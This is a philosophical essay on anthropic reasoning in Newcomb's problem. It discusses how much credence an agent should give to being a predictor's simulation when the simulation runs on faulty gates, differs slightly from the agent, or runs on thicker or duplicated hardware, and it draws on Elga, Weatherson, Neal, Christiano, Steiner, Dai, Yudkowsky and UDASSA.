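The redescription test is harder to pass. Suppose a gate has a sound core, but a chance device disables it 2% of the time and makes the output random. The gate is right 99% of the time, as is a gate that has no sound core and is simply disposed to be right that often. If a thousand such operations all come out right and the gates have sound cores, the chance that none of the correct outputs was a lucky malfunction is only about 1 in 26,000. The computer then almost certainly only mimicked the program and, taken strictly, had no experience. If the gates have no sound cores, the quantity of experience is close to 1, at least by the formula 2*r*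 − 1. Sometimes a gate's inner workings will settle which description is correct. But an engineer could describe heat noise in a transistor either as a disturbance to a sound gate or as part of how the gate works, and it is hard to believe that the agent's choice of boxes should depend on which description the engineer uses.

The fraction also fails the test of insulation. With perfect gates, the simulation would have passed through the same states and given the same answer, and the predictor would have filled the box in the same cases. But *w* would have been 1 instead of 0.85, and with a prize of $1,100 the agent would have taken one box instead of two.

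With that prize, taking both boxes is a mistake, because it leaves the agent with $1,000 when one-boxing would have brought $1,100. So the weight of 0.85 does not agree with the best policy either, though the mistake is small and disappears with a million dollars in the box. The discount can't be defended on the ground that unreliable gates usually make predictions unreliable, because the decision rule already includes that effect in *d*, the difference that the simulated choice makes to the chance of a full box. Suppose the agent does not know how the run will go, and the faults reduce *d* to 0.85. One-boxing is then the better policy for prizes above $1,176. An agent who also sets *w* to 0.85 one-boxes only for prizes above $1,384, because it has discounted the simulation twice for the same faulty gates.

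## Copies that only resemble the agent

The simulation on unreliable gates still had exactly the agent's thoughts. A predictor might instead use reliable hardware but get parts of the agent's mind wrong. The simulated person might lack a few childhood memories, see the room in less detail, or reason slightly differently but usually make the same choice.

Calling such a simulation "90% of a copy" could mean that it has a 90% chance of being an exact copy, a 90% resemblance to the agent, or a 90% chance of choosing as the agent does. If a predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates either the agent or a complete stranger, there is a 50% chance of an exact copy, but neither simulation half resembles the agent. A simulation could share all but one of the agent's memories and still choose differently because it lacks the memory of reading Aaronson's blog post. A statistical rule based on age and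 occupation might match most people's choices without resembling anyone.

Aaronson defines "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior", which makes copying and predicting the same thing. Cooper and colleagues consider a similar idea, that an agent should perhaps treat anything certain to act as it does as an exact copy, even if the predictor simulates nobody. But matching choices is not enough, because a program that always prints "one box" matches every one-boxer, yet their decisions have no effect on what it prints. This is why the decision rule uses *d*, the difference the choice makes to the chance of a full box. For a predictor that is right 75% of the time, the chance of a match is 0.75, but *d* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

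### Locations the agent can rule out

Elga's principle splits credence evenly between locations that the agent could not tell apart. Suppose the agent knows that the simulated room has blue walls and the real room has green ones, and it sees green. The principle does not apply here, because the green walls rule out being the simulation. That possibility gets a weight of 0, however closely the simulation resembles the agent in other ways. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) proposes the same all-or-nothing rule for cosmology, that we should count precisely those observers who we could be, given our background information.

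An agent can use a difference between the original and the simulation to tell which one it is only if it knows which has which feature. If the predictor tossed a fair coin to decide whether the real or the simulated room would be green, an agent who sees green still has even odds of being the simulation. So a simulation can look quite different from the original and still count fully.

Differences too small to notice cause another problem, which Weatherson illustrates with a student called Dakota. Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of her and puts the thousand Dakotas in numbered cells. Cell 0 is green, and the colours shift by imperceptible steps through blue at cell 250, red at cell 500 and yellow at cell 750, then back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart, so Elga's principle gives neighbours equal credence, and therefore gives all the cells equal credence. A Dakota looking at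 bright green walls must then think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in cell 0.

Weatherson thinks Elga has two good responses. Elga could deny that neighbouring colours are ever indistinguishable, as Delia Graff Fara has argued. Or he could call two locations similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same locations, which is not true of any two neighbouring cells. Either change removes the absurd result, but then the principle no longer tells Dakota how much credence to give cell 1, which she cannot rule out.

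The graded weights that Tomasik proposes for noisy observations fill this gap. Suppose Dakota's judgement of colour has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten cells, and the walls look to her exactly like cell 0. Then cell 1 gets 99.5% as much credence as cell 0, cell 10 gets 61%, cell 30 gets about 1%, and the red cell gets almost none. These weights measure how likely each Dakota was to see what she sees, not how much each resembles her, and all the Dakotas are exact duplicates except for their walls.

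### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson's main complaint about Elga's principle applies even to exact copies. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. We have no comparable basis for assigning a probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, Weatherson calls the roulette spin risky and the attack uncertain. He argues that an agent who does not know which copy it is faces uncertainty, and that Elga's principle turns this ignorance into a precise guide to action.

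Elga's argument works only if the sleeper, Al, learns nothing about the coin toss when he wakes. Weatherson replies that Al does learn something, since he sees certain colours, feels certain pains and has certain passing thoughts. Al has no evidence that these bear on whether he is the original, but he doesn't know that they are irrelevant either.

Uncertainty can spread in this way even to an event whose chance is known. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, then hears that he has won. The die landed on two if and only if horse two won, so Jane should now be as unsure about the die as about the race. Similarly, when the experimenters wake only one person, Al learns that the coin landed Heads if and only if he is the original, so his uncertainty about who he is spreads to the coin.

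On this view, symmetry requires only that the agent give the same range of credences to being the original and to being the copy, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1. If the simulation is exact and the transparent box holds $1,000, a range of 0.4 to 0.6 leaves the agent without clear advice for prizes between $667 and $1,500. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 leaves the agent without clear advice between $250 and $4,000. With a range of 0 to 1, as before, no prize is large enough for the advice to be clear.

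Weatherson also argues that equal credences violate countable additivity when there are infinitely many copies. Countable additivity is the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. In one example, Morgan learns that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of her and numbered them. If she gives every number equal credence, each must get zero, so the credences sum to zero, although she is certain that one of the numbers is hers. A predictor with a finite computer cannot run infinitely many simulations, but Weatherson constructs another case in which the possibility of infinitely many duplicates causes a similar failure even though that possibility has probability zero.

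He admits that this argument is not conclusive, because some theorists reject countable additivity anyway. His point about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on how much the agent knows about the predictor. Someone who has read the simulation's specifications may have good reason to assign a particular probability to its having certain experiences.

### Conditioning on everything one remembers

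Neal's approach, which he calls full non-indexical conditioning, uses such chances directly. You update your beliefs on the fact that somebody with exactly your memories exists, and ignore the fact that this person is you.

Neal illustrates the need for detail with an experiment that has between one and twenty subjects, with every number equally likely at first. You are one of the subjects. Each tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, twenty subjects become about seven times as likely as one. But you also know that some subject has your hair colour, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. Each extra subject adds a tiny chance that such a person takes part, so updating on everything makes twenty subjects twenty times as likely as one. Neal considers this the right answer, since you were more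 likely to be recruited for a larger experiment.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) agrees that conditioning on exact memories is correct in principle, but says a coarser description is enough for a coarser question. Someone estimating what fraction of people are Welsh can condition on being Welsh and ignore the rest. An agent facing a predictor can likewise ignore details that are equally likely in the simulation and in the real room, but not details that simulations tend to get wrong.

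Near-copies cause no special difficulty on this approach. Neal observes that Beauty's two wakings in the Sleeping Beauty problem would never be exactly alike. For example, a fly on the wall might crawl upwards on Monday and downwards on Tuesday. Tails still gives two chances, and heads only one, for somebody to have exactly the experience she is having. The other waking counts because it could have been this same experience, regardless of how similar it turned out to be.

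Applied to Newcomb's problem, this gives a formula for the weight. If it is very unlikely that the original and the simulation both have exactly the agent's present experience, then

*w* = (chance that the simulation has this experience) / (chance that the original has it).

A perfect simulation would always share the experience, so in that case the agent still needs Elga's principle to divide its credence. For imperfect simulations, the formula gives unexpected results.

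| What the agent knows about the simulation | What the agent notices | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|
| It alters some memories, leaving no sign | Nothing unusual | 1 |
| In 40% of runs, its memories contain an obvious contradiction; real ones never do | No contradiction | 0.6 |
| It never includes a fly; half of all real rooms have one | A fly | 0 |
| It never includes a fly; half of all real rooms have one | No fly | 2 |

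For the first row, suppose a mind has 1,000 bits and the simulation flips each with a probability of 1%. The chance that no bit changes is about 1 in 23,000, so the simulation is almost never an exact copy. But if the altered memories are as plausible as real ones, the agent can't tell whether its own memories have been altered, so the simulation gets full weight.

In the last row, a coarser simulation gets more weight than the original, because every simulation sees no fly but only half of the originals do. This weighting agrees with the best policy chosen in advance. One-boxing whenever there is no fly ensures that the opaque box is always filled but costs the real agent $1,000 only half the time, so it is worthwhile if the prize is above $500. An agent who sees a fly should take both boxes, since no simulation sees one.

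### Likeness as a weight

So far, resemblance alone has not affected how much weight a copy gets, and there are very few explicit proposals that it should. Tomasik's partial weights come close, but they express the chance that a being shares your observations, and he adds that with a fine enough description, it either shares them or does not. Srednicki and Hartle allow unequal probabilities of being different copies, but the alternatives they discuss spread credence evenly over a wider or narrower class of observers. None of them assigns a particular fraction of your credence to a being with 90% of your memories.

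The idea still has some appeal, because it seems odd that a simulation should count fully when it is exact but not at all once the agent knows that one trivial memory is different. Yet a series of tiny changes could turn any agent into any other, or into a mind with no resemblance to it, just as the cells lead from green to red. Any cut-off along such a series would be arbitrary. A weight that falls gradually avoids the cut-off but requires a measure of likeness, and there are many possible measures, such as the number of shared memories, the similarity of answers to a questionnaire, or differences in brain activity.

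*self similarity experiment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Tobias Baumann's method for estimating an upper bound on how similar two people can be. He compared himself at different moments, presumably because nobody else is likely to be more like him. That gives a standard of comparison, but someone must still decide which features to compare. Such choices can matter a great deal. For example, *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* shows that the expected value of the cosmological constant, which governs the universe's accelerating expansion, depends enormously on how one weights possible universes, and argues that many weightings are plausible.

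Suppose we settle on bits and multiply the weight by 0.01 for each bit that differs. Now let someone run every possible variant of a 1,000-bit mind. The exact copy has weight 1. The 1,000 variants with one changed bit weigh 10 together, and the 499,500 with two changed bits weigh almost 50. Adding up all the variants gives

(1 + 0.01)^1,000 ≈ 21,000.

The less similar copies therefore far outweigh the exact one. The agent becomes more than 99.99% confident that it is a variant, most likely one with about ten changed bits, even if it can check its memories and find that none of those bits differ.

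A steeper discount would prevent this, but it would have to depend on the size of the mind. If each changed bit multiplies the weight by 0.001, the total for 1,000 bits is about 2.7, which is tolerable. Neal roughly estimates how many sets of memories people could have by allowing one bit for each of the brain's hundred billion neurons. To keep the total as low for a mind of that size, each changed bit would have to divide the weight by a hundred billion. A copy with a single changed bit would then get almost no weight, so the gradual discount would in effect be a cut-off.

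Probabilities do not cause this swamping. A simulation that flips each bit with 1% probability also has a small chance of producing any particular variant, but the chances of all the variants in one run add up to (0.99 + 0.01)^1,000 = 1. The total weight therefore grows with the number of simulations run, not with the number of variants each one could have produced.

### Discounting twice

An agent who lowers *w* because a simulation often chooses differently repeats the error described for faulty gates, since *d* already accounts for those differences. Suppose a predictor is right 75% of the time, the opaque box may hold $3,000, and the transparent box holds $1,000. One-boxing brings an average of 0.75 × $3,000 = $2,250, while two-boxing brings 0.25 × $3,000 + $1,000 = $1,750. Under the decision rule, an agent with *w* = 1 and *d* = 0.5 compares $1,500 with $1,000 and correctly takes one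 box. An agent who also lowers *w* to 0.5 compares 0.5 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $750 with $1,000, takes both boxes, and is $500 worse off on average. The same mistake occurs for every opaque-box prize between $2,000 and $4,000.

Setting *w* to 0.5 can be right. A thirder does so when the predictor simulates the agent only if the coin lands Tails. The simulated choice then fully determines the contents of the box, so *d* is 1 and the product is again 0.5. The agent can account for the predictor's unreliability in either *w* or *d*, but not in both.

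Tomasik describes a parallel mistake, which he credits Adrian Hutter with pointing out. God tosses a biased coin and creates one copy of you on Heads and two on Tails. Each copy that guesses correctly gains one unit of welfare, and you care about all the copies equally. A correct guess of Tails earns twice as much in total, so you should guess Heads only if its probability is above 2/3. You get the same threshold if you count only your own gain but treat Tails as twice as likely because it contains two of you. The mistake is to count the second copy in both the payoff and the probability, which raises the threshold to 4/5. With a 3/4 chance of Heads, you would then guess Tails and expect 0.5 units in total instead of 0.75.

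To avoid the mistake, the agent has to know where the predictor's errors come from. Neal distinguishes a careless assistant, who sometimes spoils the result of an accurate simulation, from a simulation that goes wrong when a participant thinks of one particular argument. The assistant's mistakes affect everyone alike, so *w* stays at 1 and only *d* falls. But if simulated participants never think of the argument, a participant who does can conclude that they are not simulated and should take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is on average.

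### Applying the four tests

Weighting copies by their likeness to the agent fails the redescription test. Suppose the engineer stores one memory as three identical bits instead of one. Changing that memory now multiplies the copy's weight by 0.000001 instead of 0.01. With a million dollars in the box, this difference in encoding makes the agent switch from one-boxing to two-boxing.

Neal's ratio depends on what counts as part of an experience, though not on the encoding. Tomasik imagines that Bob and Joe differ only in that Bob has a little yellow duck at the edge of his vision, which his brain processes but he never notices. Tomasik counts the two as indistinguishable because Bob cannot use the duck to tell which one he is. That seems to be the right standard for a decision too.

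Weighting copies by their likeness to the agent meets the smoothness requirement only if the discount for less similar copies is gentle enough to allow swamping. Neal's ratio meets it as long as the agent's senses and memory are a little noisy, because the chance of having a given experience then changes gradually.

Neither weight passes the test of insulation. Suppose the predictor changes the name of the simulated person's kindergarten teacher, which has no effect on the choice. If each changed bit multiplies the weight by 0.01, a one-bit difference raises the prize needed to justify one-boxing from $1,000 to $100,000. Neal's ratio does not change if the agent has no idea which name is real. But if the agent remembers the real name and knows that it is real, *w* falls to 0, and no prize is large enough to justify one-boxing.

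This need not be a mistake. If the simulated person also knows which name marks the simulation, it will take one box, and the real agent can take both and get $1,001,000. But suppose the predictor simulates the agent's twin, who has a different name and childhood and does not suspect being simulated. The twin's choice matches the agent's 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent knows it is not the twin, so *w* is 0 and CDT recommends taking both boxes, for an average of $11,000. One-boxing would average $990,000, so the weight fails the test of agreement.

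A likeness weight might do better here, since any weight above about 0.001 is enough with a million dollars at stake. But it would do so only by luck, because giving the twin a different hair colour would lower the weight without making the twin's choice less informative.

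## Whether thicker or duplicated hardware counts for more

A simulation can share all of the agent's thoughts, never make an error, and still run on more hardware than it needs. The predictor might build it with wires twice as thick, or have it perform every operation twice, like the error-correcting computer that Neal asks about. Thickness here means the amount of matter in each part of a computer, where extra matter does not change the computation. Bostrom argued that sliding insulation into a computer's wires can turn one experience into two. If so, this raises the question of whether the experience already counted double before anyone inserted the insulation.

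### A computer two atoms thick

The computer scientist Paul Christiano imagines a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of you. Someone could split it into two computers, each one atom thick, and both would keep running the same simulation. Either the thick computer already has as much weight as the two thin ones together, or splitting it adds weight.

Christiano accepts the first answer, even though it means that two computers running the same program count differently if one contains more matter. He also sees no way to compare copper with other materials without making arbitrary choices. But he thinks the second answer is worse, because it gives moral value to the act of dividing a computer, and it is hard to say when the extra weight appears. If each layer could already run by itself while the two were touching, separating them changes only whether they touch. It is hard to see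 why that should matter, especially since some computers are not solid objects whose parts touch.

His hardest case is a pair of thin computers that run separately but compare their states from time to time and self-destruct if they find a difference. If joining two computers removes a copy, perhaps each comparison removes one too. Machines that compare states once a year look like two computers, while machines that compare after every operation look like one computer with a safety check. There is no obvious point between these intervals at which two computers become one.

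This is a good objection to a sudden change, but the weight might rise gradually from 1 to 2 as the layers become more independent, as it could with Bostrom's leaky insulation. Two machines might weigh 1.3 together if they compare states every hundred operations, and 1.9 if they do so every million. However, the weight would still depend on a self-destruct mechanism that never goes off, and an engineer could raise the weight by disconnecting the mechanism, even though both simulations would run exactly as before.

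Another way out is to deny that two separate computers outweigh one, as Unification does. Christiano thinks this causes serious problems with Boltzmann brains, brains that random fluctuations briefly assemble, complete with false memories. If repetition adds no weight, our orderly experiences count for no more than the chaotic ones of Boltzmann brains, which is the problem Bostrom raised with his temperature readings. Christiano adopts a theory that he credits to the computer engineer Wei Dai. It gives the thick computer double weight because that computer contains twice as many places where a short description can locate the simulation.

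### One bet or two

In *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, Charlie Steiner argues against giving thicker hardware more weight. He imagines computers printed on flat sheets, each running a simulated person. Sticking a sheet to its mirror image makes one thicker computer, and peeling them apart gives two thin ones. In his version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, there is either one thin computer or two, and each simulated person can bet on which. The right betting odds give two computers a probability of 2/3, because twice as many people place the bet in that case.

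Now suppose there is either one thin computer or one double computer. If thickness counts, the simulated person should again bet as though the double computer had a probability of 2/3. The probability would be 10/11 for a computer ten times as thick and 1000/1001 for one a thousand times as thick. Steiner rejects these figures because the experimenter offers the person on the thick computer only one bet.

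Neal's wager, which pays $2 on Tails and costs $3 on Heads, shows the difference. Suppose Heads means one thin computer. If Tails means two thin computers, as in the original experiment, each wins $2 on Tails, and always accepting makes an average profit of 50 cents. If Tails means one double computer, accepting wins only $2 in total on Tails, and the average is a loss of 50 cents. Yet someone who gives Tails a credence of 2/3 because the computer is twice as thick expects to gain 33 cents, and so accepts. If the Tails computer were a thousand times as thick, the same reasoning would lead a person to risk $900 to win $1, losing $449.50 on average.

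Steiner also imagines asking a double computer how many meals to order from a Chinese restaurant. It runs the same program as a thin one, so it would give the same answer, whereas two people in a box could ask for two meals. Someone could program the simulated person to measure the computer's thickness and care more about their own desires when it was thicker. But this would not show that thickness adds experience, since someone could also program the person to care more at high tide, and nobody would conclude that high tides produce experience.

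The food order is weaker evidence than it seems, because two people on separate thin computers would also order one meal each if neither could detect the other. We know to send two meals only because we can see two boxes. The bets likewise depend on how many places there are to pay out money. Steiner comes close to accepting this when he concludes that "experience", in his sense, comes from the ways a computer can interact with the world.

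If the experimenter pays each layer of the double computer separately, the person wins or loses twice, and the right odds return to 2/3, although nothing inside the computer has changed. In a similar variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, the experimenters honour only the bet that Beauty makes on Monday. Even odds are then fair, but a thirder still gives Tails a probability of 2/3, and notes that half of that is the probability that it is Tuesday, when the bet is void. Someone who thinks that a double computer has two experiences can likewise keep a credence of 2/3 when the bet is paid only once, and say that each experience accounts for only half a bet.

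So the bets determine only the product of the credence and the stake, not the credence itself. Steiner warns in a note that betting is not always a valid guide to probability. His example is the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about someone who cannot remember which exit he has reached. He thinks betting works in his own case because the payouts are so simple. The product is what matters to an agent facing a predictor anyway, and Steiner's bets do show that doubling the credence without also halving the stake is a mistake.

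### What an extra copy is worth

Christiano's objection to the second answer was partly moral and depended on the assumption that a second identical copy has substantial value. Dai questions that assumption in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He defines independent identical copies as copies of a mind that do not influence each other but stay the same because they run the same program on the same inputs.

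Dai supposes that you and everyone else live in a simulation with 100 identical copies. The organisation that runs them is almost out of money, and you may choose what it does next. Under option A, it shuts down 99 copies and maintains the last one until the end of the universe. Under option B, it gambles its remaining money at odds of 99 to 1, keeping all 100 copies running if it wins and shutting them all down if it loses. Each option preserves one copy on average, so a utilitarian who adds up the value of every copy is indifferent. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too.

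Dai calls the intuition behind this "identical copy immortality", meaning that losing some copies does little harm as long as one survives. The intuition also explains why we see little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of a single blissful mind. But Dai does not know how to fit it into a moral theory. If copies elsewhere make our deaths less bad, then copies in other quantum branches or other possible worlds should too, yet hardly anyone takes much comfort in those. He also says that some of his own ideas conflict with the intuition.

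Some readers suggested that people choose A simply because they dislike risk. Another replied that we avoid risks with money because our first $100 is worth more to us than our last, so this explanation still needs a reason why the first copy should be worth more than the hundredth, which was Dai's original question. A different reader supposed that someone else was certain to keep another 50 copies running. Indifference between A and B then seems more reasonable, because neither choice can end the simulation. This suggests that people prefer A largely because they don't want the simulated world to disappear.

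If a person's value is proportional to the thickness of their computer, someone running on a computer two atoms thick should be indifferent between moving to one that is one atom thick and taking a 50% chance of being switched off, but almost anyone would rather move. If identical copies add little value, then dividing a thick computer also adds little, and Christiano's second answer is less troubling as a claim about ethics.

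None of this affects how likely the agent is to be the predictor's simulation. Even if two copies are worth no more than one, the agent could still be either of them. In Newcomb's problem the payoff is a single sum of money for the original agent, however many simulations there are. The agent's view about the value of extra copies therefore gives it no reason to raise or lower *w*.

### Copies that merge again

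Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, takes up a question closer to the agent's in *The Anthropic Trilemma*. He asks what a person who can be copied should expect to experience, and whether someone who runs redundantly on three processors gets three times as much weight as someone who runs on one. He starts with an imaginary species, the Ebborians, whose brains are flat sheets that can split down their thickness into two thinner sheets. If such brains were digital and stayed synchronised, two of them should also be able to merge again.

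Yudkowsky provisionally assumes that three copies have three times as much experience as one, and uses this to design a way of winning the lottery. You run as a computer program and buy a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. Your program pauses before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds to see the result, and then merges them into one. If it loses, the computer wakes only one of you. On that assumption, the trillion copies outweigh the billion-to-one odds by a thousand to one, so you should be about 99.9% confident that you will wake up to find you have won.

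He sees five possible responses and is not satisfied with any of them.

- You can accept that temporary computing power lets you steer your own future experience, which he compares to having psychic powers.
- You can expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, as Bostrom suggested to him. But anyone who sees a win is almost certain to remain a winner, so these expectations break the ordinary rules for combining probabilities.
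- You can deny that any future experience is yours in particular. It would then make no sense to expect to wake up tomorrow as yourself and not as Britney Spears.
- You can deny that extra copies add weight. This brings back the problem of Boltzmann brains, and it may not even stop the trick, because each copy could briefly see a slightly different scene and forget it before merging.
- You can look to quantum mechanics, where splitting and merging leave the total weight of the branches unchanged. Nobody knows how to write a similar rule for computers, since the number of processors can rise or fall.

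Counting copies by the amount of matter in the computers running them removes the puzzle about splitting, but it doesn't prevent the lottery trick. Cutting a thick computer in two or gluing it back together would leave the total unchanged. But a lottery winner could still add matter. Running for ten seconds on a computer a trillion times as thick would have the same effect as making a trillion copies.

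Yudkowsky later said he was moving towards the idea that twice as much material makes twice as much person, though he was not yet convinced. His reasons were that there is no exact point at which the halves of a flat computer become separate causal processes, and that weighting by matter resembles how quantum probabilities behave. The first is a reason to avoid a sudden change in the amount of person, but a gradual measure of independence would avoid it too. The second is only an analogy, because the quantum rule conserves a total that an engineer can't increase by adding copper.

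Another reader asked whether a mind encoded in the rods of a mechanical computer would contain more person than one scattered across the memory of many machines. Yudkowsky said he had no idea. Someone else objected that a program could not detect the thickness of its hardware. That objection has limited force, because a program cannot detect how many separate copies of it exist either, and a thirder still counts those.

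An early commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, who had been thinking about such problems since 1997, tried for years to make probabilities of future experience work before reaching the more radical conclusion that they should have no role in a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves. If so, the agent facing the predictor should stop trying to derive *w* from the hardware. But many of our preferences, as the commenter conceded, are about what we expect to experience, and it is not obvious how to restate them without such probabilities. The predictor case avoids this difficulty because the agent cares only about the money.

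### What makes two implementations independent

Someone who counts separate computers but ignores thickness needs a rule for telling when there are two computers rather than one. Jacques Mallah faces this problem when he tries to derive the probabilities of quantum mechanics by counting the ways the physical world implements computations. Without a criterion for when two implementations are independent, he could count the same physical process many times.

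A natural criterion for counting two implementations separately is whether we could change either one without changing the other. Two computers in different cities meet it. Bostrom's wire seems to fail it until someone insulates the wire's halves from each other. The criterion gives no clear answer for Christiano's self-destructing pair, because flipping a bit in one machine has no effect on the other until the next comparison, which then destroys both. The machines might be independent over an hour but dependent over a day. The count would therefore depend on the period we chose, and the time taken by one operation, one thought or one decision about boxes could each give a different answer.

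Computers can also run several computations on the same hardware, the reverse of what a thick computer does. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, discusses clusters of graphics processors that run large language models and often interweave the computations for many chat responses. Supposing that each computation would produce consciousness when run alone, he asks whether one cluster can contain many interwoven minds or at most one. He finds both views coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

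The thickness of a simulation run on such a cluster is itself unclear. Suppose the machine simulates a hundred people by switching rapidly between them. Each simulation might get credit for all the hardware, since it uses all of it in turn, or for a hundredth of it. If the cluster has as much matter as the agent's own hardware, *w* is 1 on the first method and 0.01 on the second. The second method raises the prize needed to justify one-boxing from $1,000 to $100,000, though the increase would be smaller if the predictor simulated fewer people.

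In an ordinary computer, it is hard even to identify the parts whose thickness we want to measure. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. A Bitcoin-mining chip fits this description because each circuit always does the same step of the calculation. Human brains also fit it to a fair extent, since the visual cortex keeps working on vision for years. A general-purpose computer uses the same circuits for one task after another, so no particular piece of it is the simulated visual cortex. Shiller suggests that enbrainment could affect which mental states a system has, but he does not derive a weight from it.

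There may sometimes be no exact number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider the possibility of an entity that is indeterminate between being one conscious subject and seventeen. A predictor's computer with seventeen loosely connected layers might be an example. With $1,000 in the transparent box, a weight of 1 favours one-boxing for prizes above $1,000, and a weight of 17 favours it for prizes above $59. The agent would have no clear advice for any prize in between, even though the computer makes a single prediction that always matches the choice.

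### A thicker predictor

Suppose the agent runs on one computer and the predictor runs an exact simulation of it on another that differs only in thickness. The predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the simulation takes one box, so *d* is 1. If thickness counts, *w* is the thickness of the predictor's computer divided by the thickness of the agent's.

| Thickness of predictor ÷ agent (*w*) | Credence in being the simulation | Prize *M* | Sure sum *K* | CDT's choice | Agent receives | Best policy would bring |
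|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1,000 | $1,500 | Both boxes | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | $1,000 | $1,500 | One box | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $1,500 | $1,000 | One box | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | $1,500 | $1,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,500 |

In the second row, the agent compares 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $667 with 1/3 × $1,500 = $500 and takes one box. The predictor foresees this and fills the opaque box, so the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had taken both boxes, the predictor would have left the opaque box empty and the agent would have received $1,500. In the fourth row, the thin simulation gets too little weight. The agent compares 1/3 × $1,500 = $500 with 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $667, takes both boxes, and gets $500 less than it would have by taking one. The extra copper changes the agent's choice in both cases, even though it doesn't affect what the simulation thinks or how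 accurate the prediction is.

Larger differences in thickness lead to stranger choices. An agent following CDT would give up the $1,000 in the transparent box for any prize above $1 if the predictor were a thousand times as thick as the agent. If the predictor were less than a thousandth as thick, the agent would take both boxes even with the usual million at stake. Thickness can therefore change the choice at the usual stakes, where most disputes about the weight make no difference.

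Thickness passes the test of redescription in the case that first raised the problem, because Neal's error-correcting computer contains the same amount of matter whether an engineer calls it one machine or two. Thickness fails the test when the agent has a brain and the predictor has a computer. A typical neuron contains millions of times as much matter as a transistor, so comparing the two part by part gives a *w* below a millionth, and the agent takes both boxes even with a million dollars at stake. But if the predictor's computer weighs 14 tonnes and the agent's brain weighs 1.4 kilograms, comparing total mass gives a *w* of 10,000, and the agent takes one box. The idea that matter counts does not determine which comparison to make, which is the arbitrariness Christiano expected.

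Weighting computers by thickness avoids sudden changes better than any rule that counts whole computers. Adding one layer of atoms to a wire a thousand atoms thick changes the weight by a tenth of a percent, and splitting a computer in two leaves the total weight unchanged. A rule that gives a joined pair a weight of 1 and a separated pair a weight of 2 has to jump between them at some point during the separation, unless it measures independence by degrees.

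Weighting by thickness fails the test of insulation completely, because thickness by definition makes no difference to the computation. The predictor could change the agent's choice by replacing its wires with thicker or thinner ones. The agent could also change its own choice by thickening its wires, which would lower *w*. Counting independent implementations has a similar fault, since the predictor can double the count by dividing its hardware with a sheet of plastic.

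Thickness also fails the test of agreement, which requires a weight of 1 for an exact simulation whose choice fully determines the prediction. Someone who believes that thickness counts can fix this as Steiner's bets suggest. If a double computer has two experiences, the two together produce only one prediction, so the agent can credit each with half of the effect. In the second row of the table, *w* is still 2 but *d* becomes 0.5. The agent then compares 2 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $1,000 with $1,500 and correctly takes both boxes. In the fourth row, where the agent is the thicker one, each of its two experiences should be assigned half of the $1,000 loss, and the agent correctly takes one box.

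The halving is only an accounting convention, because the layers of a solid wire cannot choose separately and there is no fact about what one layer's choice alone would do. It also makes thickness cancel out of every decision, so the agent would choose the same boxes if it ignored how thick the wires are.

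## Weighting a copy by how short its description is

Christiano counts the double computer twice because he accepts a general theory of weights, in which an experience gets more weight if the shortest computer program that outputs it is shorter. If the theory works, an agent can use the same calculation for altered memories, thick wires and duplicated hardware, without first deciding how many minds there are.

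### Random programs

The theory relies on the universal distribution, a piece of mathematics that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it bits by tossing a fair coin. Most random input is useless, but sometimes the tosses happen to spell out a working program. The chance of tossing one particular program of *n* bits is 1/2^*n*, so every extra bit halves it. The weight of a string of bits *x* is the probability that the machine outputs *x*:

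*m*(*x*) = the sum of 1/2^(length of *p*) over every program *p* that outputs *x*.

In the standard version, each program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another, and the weights of all strings add up to at most 1.

A string of a million zeros has a large weight, because a program needs only about 20 bits to give the number of zeros, plus a short instruction to print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost never has a program much shorter than the record itself, so it typically weighs about 1/2^1,000,000. The length of the shortest program for a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, and the string's weight is always within a constant factor of 1/2^*K*. Simpler strings therefore get more weight, much as Occam's razor favours simpler explanations.

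No algorithm can compute these weights exactly. They also depend on the machine, because a program that is short for one machine may be long for another. Switching machines changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. Mathematicians can usually ignore this constant because ten bits hardly matter for a string of a million, but a ten-bit difference can change the weights enough to affect someone's choice between boxes.

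### From strings to experiences

In the late 1990s, Wei Dai proposed on an internet mailing list that the universal distribution also determines how likely one is to have a given experience. The idea is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, explains it in *Summary of UDASSA*. He divides consciousness into moments too short to contain a noticeable change, and treats each moment as a pattern of information. You should then think of your present moment as a random draw from all such moments, with those that have more weight more likely to be drawn. According to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Christiano seems to have reinvented the idea in 2011.

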